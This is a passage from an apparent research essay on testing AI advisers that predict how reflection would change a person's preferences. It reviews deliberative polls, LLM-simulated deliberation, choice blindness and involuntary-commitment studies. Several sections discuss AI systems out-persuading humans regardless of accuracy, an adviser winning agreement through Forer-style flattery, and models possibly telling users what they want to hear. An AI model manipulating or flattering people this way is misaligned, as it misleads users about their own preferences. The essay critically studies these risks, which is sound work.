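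Single groups are less predictable. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied Shaping Our Future, a 2021 online poll in which 617 people discussed proposals such as a national popular vote and a wealth tax in 116 small groups. They had a language model rate 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). For each extra point in a group's average rating, its opinion moved 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a 0-to-10 scale. Two groups with the same initial opinion and the same briefing could therefore be expected to finish 0.8 points apart if one group's average rating was half a point higher.

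Goyal and colleagues caution that the link between the support people heard and their change in opinion is only a correlation. The briefing might have already persuaded some people, who then both spoke in favor of the proposal and changed their own answers. That explanation is less plausible for participants who said nothing on a topic, and their opinions also moved 1.19 points for each extra point of support they heard.

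Supportive statements were associated with larger shifts when speakers justified them better, but not when the statements introduced new ideas. Goyal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people respond to good reasons. However, they measured justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a moving story about one sick child could score higher than a careful comparison of what two charities achieve.

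Luskin and colleagues studied 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 pairings of a group and an issue, to see whether discussion distorted people's views. Group members might converge to avoid disagreement, become more extreme together, or drift toward the views of the men, the better educated or the better off. None of these happened routinely or strongly, though groups had a slight tendency to converge.

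This is reassuring about the typical group, but it doesn't show that people moved toward A\*. Luskin and colleagues point out that careful weighing of the arguments can also make people converge, if one-sided news and like-minded friends had driven them apart. Telling whether convergence is a correction or a distortion requires knowing A\*.

Outside deliberative polls, results depend more visibly on who takes part and what rules they follow. Goyal and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein's finding that like-minded people become more extreme when they talk to each other, and a review of 80 papers that split about evenly between those reporting more polarization and those reporting less. Random assignment to mixed groups reduces this problem but doesn't guarantee that every group hears from every kind of person. In Dallas, no undocumented immigrants took part because the sample consisted of registered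 voters, though many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and brought their perspectives into the discussion. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) offers a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups, which could help researchers estimate how much a person's conclusion depends on the group they were assigned to.

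Moderator influence seems to be a smaller worry. More than 90% of the Dallas participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, although people may miss subtle influence. The online polls that Goyal and colleagues studied used an automated moderator that managed a queue of 45-second turns, so differences between human moderators can't explain why those groups diverged.

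The briefing materials are harder to check, because every group in a poll normally gets the same ones. If the briefing leaves out an important argument, all the groups may miss it and agree with each other, just as repeated runs of one model share its mistakes. To test the effect of the briefing directly, organizers could have two committees write separate briefings on the same issue and randomly assign each group to one briefing.

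### Averages and individuals

Farrar and colleagues note that there can be "much gross but little net change." Suppose 100 widows take part in a deliberative poll, and the number who favor leaving something to charity is 40 both before and after. The three rows below show ways this could happen.

| Yes both times | Yes to no | No to yes | No both times | Yes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
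| 25 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The net change, the number who switch to yes minus the number who switch to no, is zero in every row. The gross change, the sum of the two, ranges from 0 to 60. If the last row is correct, a forecast that deliberation would have no effect would predict the group's totals exactly but be wrong about 60 of the 100 widows.

Researchers can tell these rows apart in a deliberative poll because the same people answer twice. But if 15 widows in a control group of 100 switched in each direction without deliberating, the middle row would be no evidence that deliberation changed anyone's mind.

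Goyal and colleagues measured this kind of reshuffling, which they call opinion mixing, in two large online polls run with Meta. One, in 2022, covered harassment and safety in virtual reality, and the other, in 2023, covered generative AI. Their measure, Kendall's τ, takes every pair of participants and checks whether the one who favored a proposal more strongly beforehand still does so afterwards:

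τ = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that reverse it

If everyone moves two points in the same direction, τ is 1, because nobody has changed places. If the answers afterwards have nothing to do with the earlier ones, τ is about 0. Since the two shares add up to one, the share of pairs that reverse is (1 − τ)/2. (Goyal and colleagues broke ties at random.)

| Poll | Median τ, deliberation | Median τ, control | Pairs reversed, deliberation | Pairs reversed, control |
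|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (32 countries) | 0.248 | 0.296 | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| 2023 (4 countries) | 0.327 | 0.385 | 33.7% | 30.8% |

Participants' opinions mixed more than the control group's on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023. Goyal and colleagues conclude that deliberation leads people to genuinely reconsider their positions. But asking people again without deliberation reversed about a third of the pairs, and deliberation reversed only two or three more in every hundred. The extra mixing could also come from participants who understood a question differently after discussing it.

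Answers changed so much without deliberation that it is hard to attribute any one person's new answer to what they heard while deliberating. People probably have more stable views about their own families than about rules for virtual reality, so answers to a poll about wills might change less without deliberation.

Deliberation did not reliably bring people's views closer together either. In the 2022 poll, the control group's answers became less spread out on all but two questions, while the answers of people who deliberated became more spread out on 28 of 71. This gives little support to the view, which Michael Smith once argued for, that idealized people would converge, though a few online sessions are far from ideal conditions.

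### From public policy to a personal will

The advantage of a deliberative poll over simulations and regressions is that real people hear the best arguments against their views, sometimes from someone the policy would affect, and then decide for themselves. If they consistently moved away from what an adviser had predicted for people like them, that would be a good reason to doubt the adviser.

The reason would be stronger if the question were about policy. Someone who stops supporting a $15 minimum wage may have learned what it would do to small towns while still caring about the same things. Ana's question depends more on how much strangers matter to her compared with her children. Preferences about how to divide resources are closer to her question. In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026) note that most research treats these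 preferences as fixed traits, even though group discussion precedes most decisions that involve them.

Farrar and colleagues suspect that deliberation sometimes leads participants to think more in terms of the public interest. That is welcome when a citizen is judging a tax, but in a group discussion about wills, Ana would have to defend her choices to people who have never met her family. A reason such as "I promised my son the house" might matter little to them and still be decisive for her. If she came home in favor of a larger bequest, she might have discovered that she cares about strangers more than she had realized, or she might have adopted a way of thinking better suited to voting than to providing for a family.

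Supporters of deliberation disagree that Ana should think things through alone. *How Deliberation Happens* stresses that deliberation means reasoning together, and argues that individuals' poor performance in psychological experiments is a bad guide to what they can do in a supportive group. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, by contrast, needs no other participants. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* accepts that researchers must keep questioning whether the conditions in a deliberative poll are good. If Ana would reach different conclusions alone and in a group, an adviser that correctly predicted her conclusion alone would fail a test based on her conclusion in a group.

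## Simulated deliberation tested against real deliberative polls

A deliberative poll records what people think before and after they reflect, so researchers can put simulated participants through a version of the same event and check whether they change as the real ones did. If the idealization procedure I is the event itself, the poll has already recorded the right answer, F(s, I). This is the most direct test available of whether a model can predict how reflection changes people, which is the second of the three errors that Ana's adviser could make. Measuring accuracy on her present answers would not test this, and information experiments test it only for changes caused by a page or two of facts.

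### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017, 471 South Korean citizens took part in a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They answered before receiving any information, again after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) ran a short version of the poll with six language models. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinions, ages and sexes. The prompt gave each agent the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion about the reactors. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then debated for three rounds in groups of six, answering the survey privately at each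 stage.

The table shows the percentage who favored resuming construction, among those who chose a side. In the last column, each agent made its speeches without seeing anyone else's.

| | Start | After information | After debate | After speaking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
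| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The six models' starting figures ranged from 29% to 89%. All six ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel favored resuming it.

The table also shows that a simulation can match people's opinions at one stage without reproducing how those opinions change. Claude Haiku 5.5 started closest to the panel, but its support for the reactors fell by 17 percentage points after its agents read the summaries. Qwen 3.8 Flash almost matched the panel after the information stage, but its support had fallen by 28 points while the panel's had risen by two. A researcher who looked only at that stage would have rated Qwen the best simulation of the six.

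By contrast, DeepSeek V4.1's simulated support rose by 1.9 points from start to finish, close to the panel's 2.2, but was more than 25 points too low at every stage. Its success at predicting the change is modest, because a forecast of no change would have been off by only 2.2 points. The other five models' predictions of the change were off by more than that.

Many of the panel's members also changed their answers, which its steady percentage doesn't show. The undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, while support for resuming rose from 36.6% to 57.2% of the whole panel and support for halting rose from 27.6% to 39.5%. The ratio between the two sides hardly moved because the people who made up their minds split roughly as the others already had. When Jang and colleagues let the agents choose "undecided", between 11% and 67% did so at the start and between 0% and 27% after the debate. Depending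 on the model, 13% to 29% of the agents would have had to answer differently to match the panel's final split between the three answers. Two samples of the same public would differ by about 3% by chance alone.

When two groups of real respondents, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than five points in their initial support for nuclear power, the models ranked them correctly in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. But the models' estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

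### What moved the simulated citizens

To find out whether the agents were responding to one another, Jang and colleagues used a control they call a sealed monologue, in which the same agents make the same number of speeches but each sees only its own earlier ones. In the Shin-Kori simulation, the sealed monologue changed the final percentages by at most nine points, and in four of the six models the agents that had spoken alone ended up closer to the panel. They also ran debates on other Korean policy questions, starting with three agents on each side. In five of the six models, the average final split was nearly the same whether or not the agents could see each other's arguments. Peers had a small effect on where particular groups and agents ended up.

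People can also change their minds by thinking alone, so this result would not be a problem if the agents changed theirs alone in similar ways. But the agents' final views seem to depend more on the model than on the person. With GPT-6 Sol, groups finished close together on six of seven policy questions, whether they started unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other or evenly split. In an extreme case with GPT-6 Luna, all six agents began by preferring a better school curriculum to more childcare services, and all six ended up preferring childcare. In a national survey, 58% of people preferred childcare and 42% the curriculum.

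If Ana's adviser reached the same recommendation from several starting positions, that could therefore be because the model drifts toward one side regardless of whom it simulates.

Whether simulated agents change their minds can depend on one sentence in the prompt. When GPT-6 Sol's agents began a policy debate from their own survey answers, 48% changed sides, but none did when Jang and colleagues added a sentence telling each agent which side it supported. The other models' agents also moved much less with the added sentence. Much of the movement returned when agents answered the survey without seeing their own speeches, so they seem to have been sticking to what they had already written. Similarly, Ana's adviser might predict that she won't change her mind if its prompt mentions that she currently plans to leave everything to her children, and that she will if the prompt leaves this out.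 Either prediction would give her little evidence about the effect of reflection.

In the Shin-Kori simulation, telling agents their respondent's real initial answer brought the final percentages closer to the panel's. But many agents had come to favor the side opposite that answer after reading the summaries, and 88% to 100% of these ended up on the side they had been told, so most of the improvement came from copying a known answer.

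Jang and colleagues then showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label saying where the argument came from.

| Label on the argument | Switched sides, GPT-6 Sol | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own previous statement | 93% | 81–93% |
| No source | 75% | 36–91% |
| An expert who has studied the issue | 34% | 15–76% |
| Another participant in the group | 18% | 10–57% |

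In every model, agents were less likely to accept an argument from a fellow participant than the same argument without a source. People discount some sources too, and no human group took this test, so we don't know what the rates should be. Still, it is hard to see why labeling an argument as an agent's own should persuade more than 80% of agents. The label may make agents stay consistent, or they may treat it as an instruction about what to believe. Either way, a sentence that an adviser happens to write early in a simulated reflection could determine the final recommendation.

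These problems didn't show in the transcripts. Two other language models scored debates between GPT-6 Sol's agents on how well speakers justified their views, how respectful they were and how often they responded to each other. Debates in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high on all three as debates in which about half the agents changed sides. So a thoughtful-looking account of Ana's reflection is weak evidence that she would reflect that way.

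The poll took place in 2017, so its result could have been in the models' training data. When Jang and colleagues asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. The researchers then repeated the simulation with a fictional plant, Garam 1 and 2, and removed the date and most of the place names. No model came more than two points closer to the real panel's final percentage, and three moved further away. GPT-6 Luna fell from 45.0% to 18.7%. Leakage therefore does not explain the models' errors, and it may have inflated the accuracy of those three in the original simulation. The loss of local details in the fictional version could also explain the difference.

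### What people think of the other party

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, ran a similar test of five other models against America in One Room, the 2019 weekend in Dallas. They created 526 personas, each with 13 demographic facts about a real participant, and asked questions before and after giving the model a balanced briefing. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions for every persona. The other models answered 20, three of them for only 100 personas.

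Wali and Tayyab compared each model's change with the human one and distinguished three kinds of failure. *Reversal* is a change in the opposite direction, *overshoot* is a much larger change in the right direction, and *rigidity* is almost no change. They found all three on five statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party, with which participants rated their agreement from 0 to 10. Four were critical, such as that these people were not thinking clearly.

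| | Average change | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

GPT-5.1's simulated participants became more hostile to the other party, whereas the real participants became less hostile. The simulation did better on policy questions, with opinions moving in the wrong direction on 12 of 47.

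Gemini's overshoot falls from a factor of about six and a half to about two when the fifth statement is reverse-scored. That statement was that the other side has good reasons for its views, so agreeing with it is friendly, but Wali and Tayyab averaged it with the four critical statements without reversing the score. People's agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, which canceled out about half of the total decline in their agreement with the critical statements. With the score reversed, the average change is −0.62 for people and −1.31 for Gemini. For GPT-5.1 it is +0.53, so GPT-5.1 still moved in the opposite direction from people. But about half of that increase comes from the statement that the other side doesn't know enough, on which GPT-5.1 rose by 1.28 points and people hardly changed.

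Individual people also changed much more than the human average did. Their answers to these items changed by 2.09 points on average, counting increases and decreases alike, and only about a quarter stayed the same. With DeepSeek V3, 97% stayed the same. Some of the human changes must be ordinary fluctuation, but an adviser that always predicts no change would miss whatever part comes from reflection.

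Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini then both changed by −0.75, more than the real participants had after a weekend. Wali and Tayyab conclude that the political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. The result also means that adding irrelevant text to a prompt can shift a model's answers, so the change from before to after doesn't cleanly measure how the model uses the information. Any test of Ana's adviser should include an irrelevant text for comparison.

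The models read a briefing and answered with a single number, while the human participants also spent a weekend talking to supporters of the other party and questioning experts. That contact may have made them less hostile, and a briefing on taxes or immigration can't replace it. In Farrar and colleagues' New Haven experiment, the briefing on revenue sharing had no effect on opinions before people discussed the issue. If the same was true in Dallas, DeepSeek V3's "rigidity" might be close to the correct prediction for people who only read the briefing. GPT-5.1's reversal is harder to defend, because it would be correct only if balanced information made people more hostile and the discussion then more than undid that effect.

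In an exploratory test, Wali and Tayyab added responses from simulated group members to the prompt. GPT-5.1's reversal shrank from +0.50 to +0.17, but Gemini's overshoot nearly tripled. Asking Gemini to reason step by step did not remove its overshoot.

### Groups that agree too easily

Starting each simulation from the real person's own opinion would remove one source of error. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, simulated 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, giving each agent one participant's answer from before the discussion. Of the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. Simulations of those groups with a DeepSeek model did so 85% of the time, or 96% with reasoning switched on.

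The agents' agreement did not show that they had found the right answer. When Shao reworded the puzzle so that models were less likely to recognize it, the agents that reasoned agreed in almost every group, but on a wrong answer in 74% of groups.

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, found the same tendency on questions of opinion. Their dataset covers 2,788 Americans who discussed subjects such as euthanasia in groups of four and gave their private opinions before and after. Each simulated participant received a real participant's demographics, initial opinion and reasons for it. On a six-point scale, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Training the model on discussions by other groups of people reduced the fall to 0.06, but the model still made errors in predicting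 how people's opinions changed.

In this experiment, models that predicted individual opinions better also predicted changes better. That might seem to contradict Li and Ji's finding that realistic answers are no guide to realistic effects. But the simulated participants already knew each person's initial private opinion, so

predicted change − actual change = (predicted final opinion − initial opinion) − (actual final opinion − initial opinion) = predicted final opinion − actual final opinion

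For private opinions, the two errors are essentially the same number, so their correlation doesn't show that a model good at predicting what Ana wants now would also be good at predicting how she would change.

The studies differ on how strongly agents respond to each other. Jang and colleagues found that arguments from peers made little difference, while Chuang and colleagues found that Llama shifted too far toward its conversation partner's position. Shao found both patterns in one model. Without reasoning, the agents reached full agreement in 31% of groups when they couldn't see each other's messages and in 87% when they could. With reasoning, they agreed in 91% of groups even when they couldn't see the messages. So simulated groups can agree because the agents copy each other, or because they all run on the same model and reach the same answer independently.

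### Real people talking to language models

A model could help someone reflect without being able to predict the result. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested how conversations with language models change real people's views. Its 4,088 American participants gave opinions on policy proposals, talked to one of six models, and then gave their opinions again. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. A randomly chosen quarter of participants talked about travel instead.

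The average shifts correlated with those in the polls, so proposals that had gained support during deliberation also tended to gain support after a conversation with a model. Hewitt and colleagues found no such correlation among people who had talked about travel, so the effect seems to come from discussing the proposals. The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and the six models had similar effects.

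The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls, but after the conversations it rose by 0.11 on political questions and 0.10 on questions about chatbots. This increase was not clearly larger than the one in the travel group. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the conversations (+0.03).

Similar average shifts can therefore come from different individual changes. Suppose a Democrat rates a proposal 6 and a Republican rates it 4. The average rises from 5 to 6 if the Republican moves to 6, which brings the two into agreement, or if the Democrat moves to 8, which pushes them further apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than a political opponent would. They did not test this, and another possibility is that people soften their views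 when they meet someone who disagrees.

The study is encouraging about using a model to help Ana reflect on her will. Talking to one might be an easy way to partly idealize her preferences, and Jang and colleagues think simulated debates could raise arguments that people would otherwise miss. But the participants in *DeliberationBench* did the reflecting themselves, and nobody asked a model to predict where they would end up. A model can give Ana a good argument about her daughter's care even if it can't predict whether the argument will persuade her.

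### Do thin profiles and short sessions explain the failures?

Jang and colleagues, and Wali and Tayyab, tested a now common method of simulating opinion change, in which researchers give a model a short profile, have it play that person and record its new answer. The method failed to reproduce the results of real deliberation in two countries and with eleven models. The errors also differed from model to model, so someone using this method could have reached nearly any conclusion by choosing a different model. An adviser that uses the same method therefore needs better evidence before Ana should believe its account of how she would change.

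Defenders of simulated deliberation can reasonably point out that the profiles contained very little information. Five facts about a person are too few to predict their view of nuclear power, and 13 demographic facts reveal little about how open they are to persuasion. Park and colleagues' simulations predicted people's present answers much better with interviews than with demographics alone, so interviews might fix many of the errors in the starting opinions. It is less clear that they would fix the errors in how opinions change, because the agents in the experiments by Shao and by Chuang and colleagues started from people's real opinions and still agreed too readily.

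Jang and colleagues tried longer profiles in a separate survey of simulated citizens. The average error was 31 points when they added a life story to the demographics and 30 points when they didn't. But those stories described fictional people, so the result is weak evidence of what a model could learn from Ana's own letters.

The simulated sessions were also much shorter than the real ones. The Shin-Kori panel had three days of presentations, questions and moderated discussion, while the agents read two summaries and wrote a few sentences per round. Jang and colleagues wrote the summaries themselves, so real citizens who read only these might also have turned against the reactors. The models may therefore not be to blame for every difference after the information stage. But the short sessions and the summaries don't explain the errors in the starting opinions, which came before the agents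 had read anything, or why the agents found an argument so much more persuasive when they thought it was their own.

Both studies also mostly compared group results. The organizers of the Shin-Kori poll did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues couldn't check whose answers had changed. This limitation matters more when the group results match than when they differ. If 59% of a group choose one side and only 44% of their simulations do, at least 15 in every 100 simulations must be wrong. If both figures are 59%, anywhere from zero to 82 in every 100 could be wrong, because the simulations could be wrong about all 41 people who chose the other side and about 41 of the 59 who chose this one.

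### A test with interviews and individual records

A better test would follow individuals. Researchers could interview several hundred people at length before a deliberative poll, survey them before and after it, and have the adviser register a prediction for each person. A randomly chosen control group would do the same interview and both surveys but deliberate only afterward.

The interviews could be used to test whether knowing more about a person helps predict how they change. The adviser could make one set of predictions from demographics and initial opinions, a second that also uses the person's interview, and a third that uses someone else's interview instead. The adviser would have learned something about the individual if the person's own interview gave the best predictions, but only how people change in general if a stranger's interview worked just as well.

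The individual records would also show how well any adviser could hope to do. Suppose answers on a 0-to-10 scale change by a standard deviation of 3 points among people who deliberate and 2.6 points in the control group. If the effect of deliberation is independent of ordinary fluctuation, its share of the variance in people's changes is

(3² − 2.6²) ÷ 3² = 2.24 ÷ 9 = 25%

Even an adviser that knew exactly how deliberation affects each person could then explain only about a quarter of the variation, plus any fluctuation that is predictable. Some fluctuation is predictable because people who start at 0 or 10 can only move inward. A fair test should therefore compare the adviser with both a forecast of no change and a simple formula that predicts each person's change from their initial answer.

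Recordings of the discussions would help locate the adviser's errors. If the adviser was given everything Ana had heard and still predicted the wrong change, the error would be in how it predicted her reaction. If it went wrong only when it also had to simulate the other participants, it might predict Ana's reactions reasonably well but not her group's discussion. Chuang and colleagues compared these two settings and found larger errors when the model had to simulate the whole discussion. Their experiment has individual records from before and after the discussions, but the sessions lasted no more than half an hour and the profiles contained no long interviews. The data from the 2021 online poll that Goyal and colleagues studied link each group's transcript to its members' answers, but the poll had no control group.

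Researchers could also choose a question closer to Ana's, such as how parents should divide an estate between their children and charity. Suppose most participants move toward charity over the weekend, but a few have mentioned in their interviews that they promised a child the house. An adviser that predicted the average shift for everyone would predict the group's views well but those few participants' views badly. An adviser that correctly predicted which of them would keep the promise would give Ana a much better reason to listen to its predictions about her.

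## Whether the person later endorses the prediction

A deliberative poll lasts a few days, but Ana can think about her will for months and then judge the adviser's prediction herself. Later endorsement means that she agrees with the prediction after a period of real reflection. This test is appealing because the prediction is about what she would want. How much her agreement is worth as evidence depends on whether she saw the prediction before she made up her mind.

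### Sealing the prediction

In the stronger design, the adviser makes its prediction in March and a lawyer locks it away in a file. The file also contains the details that researchers would register for an information experiment, including a rule for what counts as a match, such as a predicted share within 10 percentage points of the one Ana chooses. Ana doesn't see the prediction, and neither do her children or her interviewer, since any of them could drop a hint. She spends six months reading, visiting a charity or two and talking to her family, without consulting the adviser. In September the interviewer records the share she now wants to leave to charity and her reasons. The lawyer opens the file only after that.

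In the weaker design, the adviser shows Ana its prediction and asks whether she agrees. If she says yes, the prediction may have described where her thinking was already heading or changed its direction. Sealing the prediction rules out the second explanation, because a prediction that nobody has read can't influence anyone.

Six months of ordinary reflection, like a month of reading, is a much weaker idealization than the one the adviser claims to predict. Ana's answer could also have changed because her daughter fell ill. Researchers could separate the average effect of reflection from the effect of such events by asking a random half of several hundred participants to reflect on their wills and comparing them with the other half.

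One advantage of showing Ana the prediction is that she may learn of a consideration she would never have reached by herself but that an idealized Ana would know about. The sealed test would count a prediction based on that consideration as a mistake. Researchers can get some of the benefits of both designs by recording Ana's view in September, then opening the file with her, asking again, and asking once more the following spring. Suppose the adviser predicted 33%, and Ana had settled on 10% but moved to 30% when she read its reasons. If she is back at 12% by spring, the prediction probably had only a passing influence. If she is still at 30%, she may have learned something she stands by, or the prediction's influence may just have lasted.

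### Whether committed patients are grateful

Psychiatrists have relied on predictions of later endorsement for decades. In 1975 Alan Stone proposed what he called the thank-you theory of civil commitment, which holds that patients treated against their will would later be grateful. According to a 1978 review by Robitscher, Stone's test was whether a reasonable person with the patient's illness would give up some freedom in that particular institution for treatment with a known range of results. A survey of real patients can't refute that test, because it concerns a hypothetical one. But the theory's name suggests a prediction about real patients, which researchers have checked.

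*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner et al., 1999) reports interviews with 433 people within two days of admission to psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and second interviews with 270 of them about a month after discharge. Of the 64 who had said on admission that they did not need to be in the hospital, 33 (52%) said at the second interview that they had needed it. Of the 198 who had said on admission that they needed it, only 9 (5%) changed their minds.

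The two percentages exaggerate the contrast because far fewer patients started out saying no. If the 42 changes had been random, about 21 patients would have switched in each direction, and the percentages would still have differed, at 33% and 11%. It is fairer to compare the number of patients who switched in each direction, 33 and 9, and that difference is still too large to be chance.

Some of the 64 had entered the hospital voluntarily. Among the involuntary patients, whom the thank-you theory is about, 61% still said they had not needed to be there. The patients did not seem grateful either, since they reported as much coercion as before and felt no better about the admission. Gardner and colleagues point out that the patients were therefore unlikely to have just been in a better mood, which should have made all their answers more positive.

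Priebe and colleagues (2009) waited longer, asking involuntary patients from 22 English hospitals a year after admission to rate whether it had been justified, from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). Only 40% chose a number above 5. That figure includes anyone who had approved from the start, so the share who changed their minds may be smaller. It also comes from 396 of the 1,570 eligible patients. Without assumptions about the rest, the share of all eligible patients who would have approved could be anywhere from 10% to 85%.

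*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, a study in ten European countries, found more approval than the English study. After three months, 62.6% of 1,353 involuntary patients approved of their admission, as did 57.7% of those who had received medication by force. The two studies differed in countries, questions and dropout rates, so the English study's lower figure after a year does not show that approval fades.

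People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* (2023), two-thirds of patients recognized at discharge that they had needed the hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that they had been there. Many of the patients interviewed for *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* also came to see their inpatient care as necessary but disliked it overall. The review *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* gives the thank-you theory more support. It describes many young patients as grateful afterwards, particularly those who had good relationships with their caregivers and the staff.

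A yes-or-no answer also may not show which alternative a person is comparing the outcome with. Katsakou and colleagues identified a group of ambivalent patients who thought the hospital had prevented harm, but also thought a shorter voluntary stay or care at home might have done so. Similarly, Ana might approve of giving a third to charity because she prefers it to giving nothing, even though she would rather give a tenth. Researchers should ask her what share she would give before they ask whether she approves of the adviser's figure.

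None of these predictions were sealed, since the patients knew that doctors, and often relatives, thought they needed treatment. In *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories of patients* (2025), one patient who was glad of a forced admission explained, "If everyone says so, then who am I?" The patients had also experienced only one of the two options, so some who approved of being in the hospital might have been just as content with a decision to leave them at home.

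Gardner and colleagues quote the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who thought a patient's later approval might show that doctors were right not to give the patient's refusal too much weight, but would not cancel the refusal. Likewise, a reliable prediction that Ana will one day approve of a bequest would not entitle anyone to make the bequest for her now.

### Agreement that comes from seeing the prediction

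In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what he told them were individual personality assessments. On average, they rated the assessments above 4 out of 5 for accuracy before learning that everyone had received the same text. Psychologists call this the Forer effect. An adviser could exploit it without deceit. Most widows would find it perceptive if the adviser said, "You love your children, but you also want your life to have mattered to people outside your family." Ana might then trust the figure of one third that followed it.

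Ana might not notice if the predicted share of an estate was wrong, even though it is more specific than a horoscope. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can miss large errors about their own views. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which researchers secretly changed voters' answers to a political survey before a Swedish election, then asked them to explain the altered answers. The voters detected no more than 22% of the changes.

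*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such errors last. In the first experiment, 140 people at a Swedish university rated 12 political proposals on a tablet and then went over four of their ratings with an experimenter. The tablet had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale, and participants corrected only half of the moved ratings. Some participants only had to confirm their ratings, while others also had to give reasons for them. A week later, attitudes had shifted in both groups, and considerably more among those who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the findings.

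Asking Ana to explain her endorsement may not show that she means it, because she might talk herself into leaving a third to charity while explaining why she would. In the second experiment, people with better analytical skills made more corrections, but people who were more politically involved did not, so caring deeply about a subject may not protect people.

The effect has limits. The experimenters presented the false answers as the participants' own, which is more misleading than presenting a prediction as a prediction, and they followed people for only a week. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants there were also less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Asking Ana how confident she is, as well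 as whether she agrees, might therefore reveal doubts that a yes would hide.

An AI system can argue for its prediction as well as state it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people could change the views of British participants in text conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, including professional canvassers and elite debaters. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

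Persuasion depended more on how many factual claims a persuader made than on how many were accurate. The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human-length messages at human speed, the systems were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

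Unlike these systems, Ana's adviser would not have instructions to persuade. But a developer who chose between versions of the adviser by how often users endorsed its predictions would be selecting partly for persuasiveness. If the adviser must show Ana its prediction, a short statement with a few reasons is safer than a long conversation.

The follow-up is a good reason to wait before asking Ana whether she agrees. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, and the AI systems' average effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. Some people may have forgotten good arguments along with bad ones, so waiting can also remove changes that deserved to last. Still, an endorsement that Ana gives a year after seeing the prediction is less likely to be an effect of the conversation than one she gives the same afternoon.

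### Giving some people the wrong prediction

Researchers can measure how readily people agree by giving some of them a prediction made for someone else. Suppose 800 people each have a personal prediction. A random half receive their own, and the other half receive a stranger's that looks the same. Six months later, 80% of the first group endorse what they received, and so do 65% of the second. The adviser's discrimination, the extra agreement that comes from receiving one's own prediction, is

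0.80 − 0.65 = 15 percentage points

With 400 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the difference is probably real. But an adviser that advertised "80% of users agree" would be overstating how well it predicts each user's preferences, because 65% would agree even if they were given each other's predictions.

We can adjust for this baseline as kappa adjusts for chance agreement. Suppose everyone who accepts a stranger's prediction would also accept the one made for them. Then only the remaining 35% can give informative answers, and 0.15 ÷ 0.35, or 43%, of them accept the adviser's prediction.

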